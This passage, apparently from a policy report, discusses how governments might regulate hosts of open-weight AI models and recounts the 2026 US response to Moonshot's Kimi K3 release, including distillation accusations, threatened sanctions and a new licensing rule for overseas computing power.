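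Even honest users would have to keep track of which models their suppliers used. The Trump administration has considered a milder measure that would require companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It also reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

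### Would a ban push users out of sight?

A ban on hosting could leave the most worrying users less supervised. If the law makes companies stop hosting the model, people who still want it will run it on their own machines or use a host in a non-party, where the parties can see much less of what they do. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments abandon export controls that don't work and pay more attention to the companies that provide access to models.

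A related objection, published in Just Security, is that export controls on open models would do little about domestic misuse and would destroy open access by requiring developers to check the identity of everyone who received the weights.

It is uncertain how many users would move. Most legitimate businesses would probably switch to a permitted model, since they have little reason to break the law for a slightly cheaper one. Running a very large model privately is also difficult. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even if each is compressed to half a byte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least 18 of them to hold the model. However, small adapted versions can run on much cheaper machines, and a determined criminal may already avoid any host that keeps records.

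Governments could also regulate hosts without banning them, for example by requiring them to screen users who ask for help with biology or hacking. A Tech Policy Press article calls banning open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Regulating hosts would keep more use under supervision, though it would leave the developer with most of its commercial reward for publishing. Users with their own copies could still remove the safeguards, as Özcan and colleagues emphasize.

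### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard.

On 22 July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and adding Moonshot to a trade blacklist. The Chinese embassy called the accusations unfounded, and Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own changes to the model's design. The threat came five days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights, and Moonshot still released them.

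Moonshot had reason to doubt that sanctions would follow. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an American interagency panel had already approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Trump and Xi were also due to meet in September.

American companies opposed broad restrictions too. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed the July industry letter against regulating open-weight models. The Decoder notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to such models. On 4 August, the White House told leading AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models. This was a setback for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

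*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation, and was relying instead on measures such as technical defences and limits on government purchases. By 18 November, American officials had still taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

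But K3 is a poor test of the deterrence condition. The United States was acting alone, and it objected mainly to how Moonshot had allegedly made the model. Keeping the weights private would not have undone any theft or smuggling. Publishing them may have made sanctions slightly more likely by alarming American officials, but no one had promised Moonshot that it would avoid sanctions by withholding them. K3 might also have fallen outside a treaty on dangerous models, because it trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests.

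A rule on overseas computing is more informative about how much a cut-off could hurt. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported the rule on 17 November, and it took effect two days later. Operators must obtain licences to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 H100s. Existing providers have 90 days to comply.

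Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. According to people familiar with the company, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign providers, because Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall. In that case, its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until around mid-2027. These estimates come from anonymous sources and assume a complete cut-off, but they suggest Moonshot would struggle to replace much of the loss.

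To get around the rule, Moonshot has stepped up efforts to rent computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it can train on their processors. European governments could close off the first route by joining a treaty and applying the same limits. The American rule may delay K4, but it applies whether or not Moonshot publishes its models, so it gives the company no reason to keep K4's weights private.
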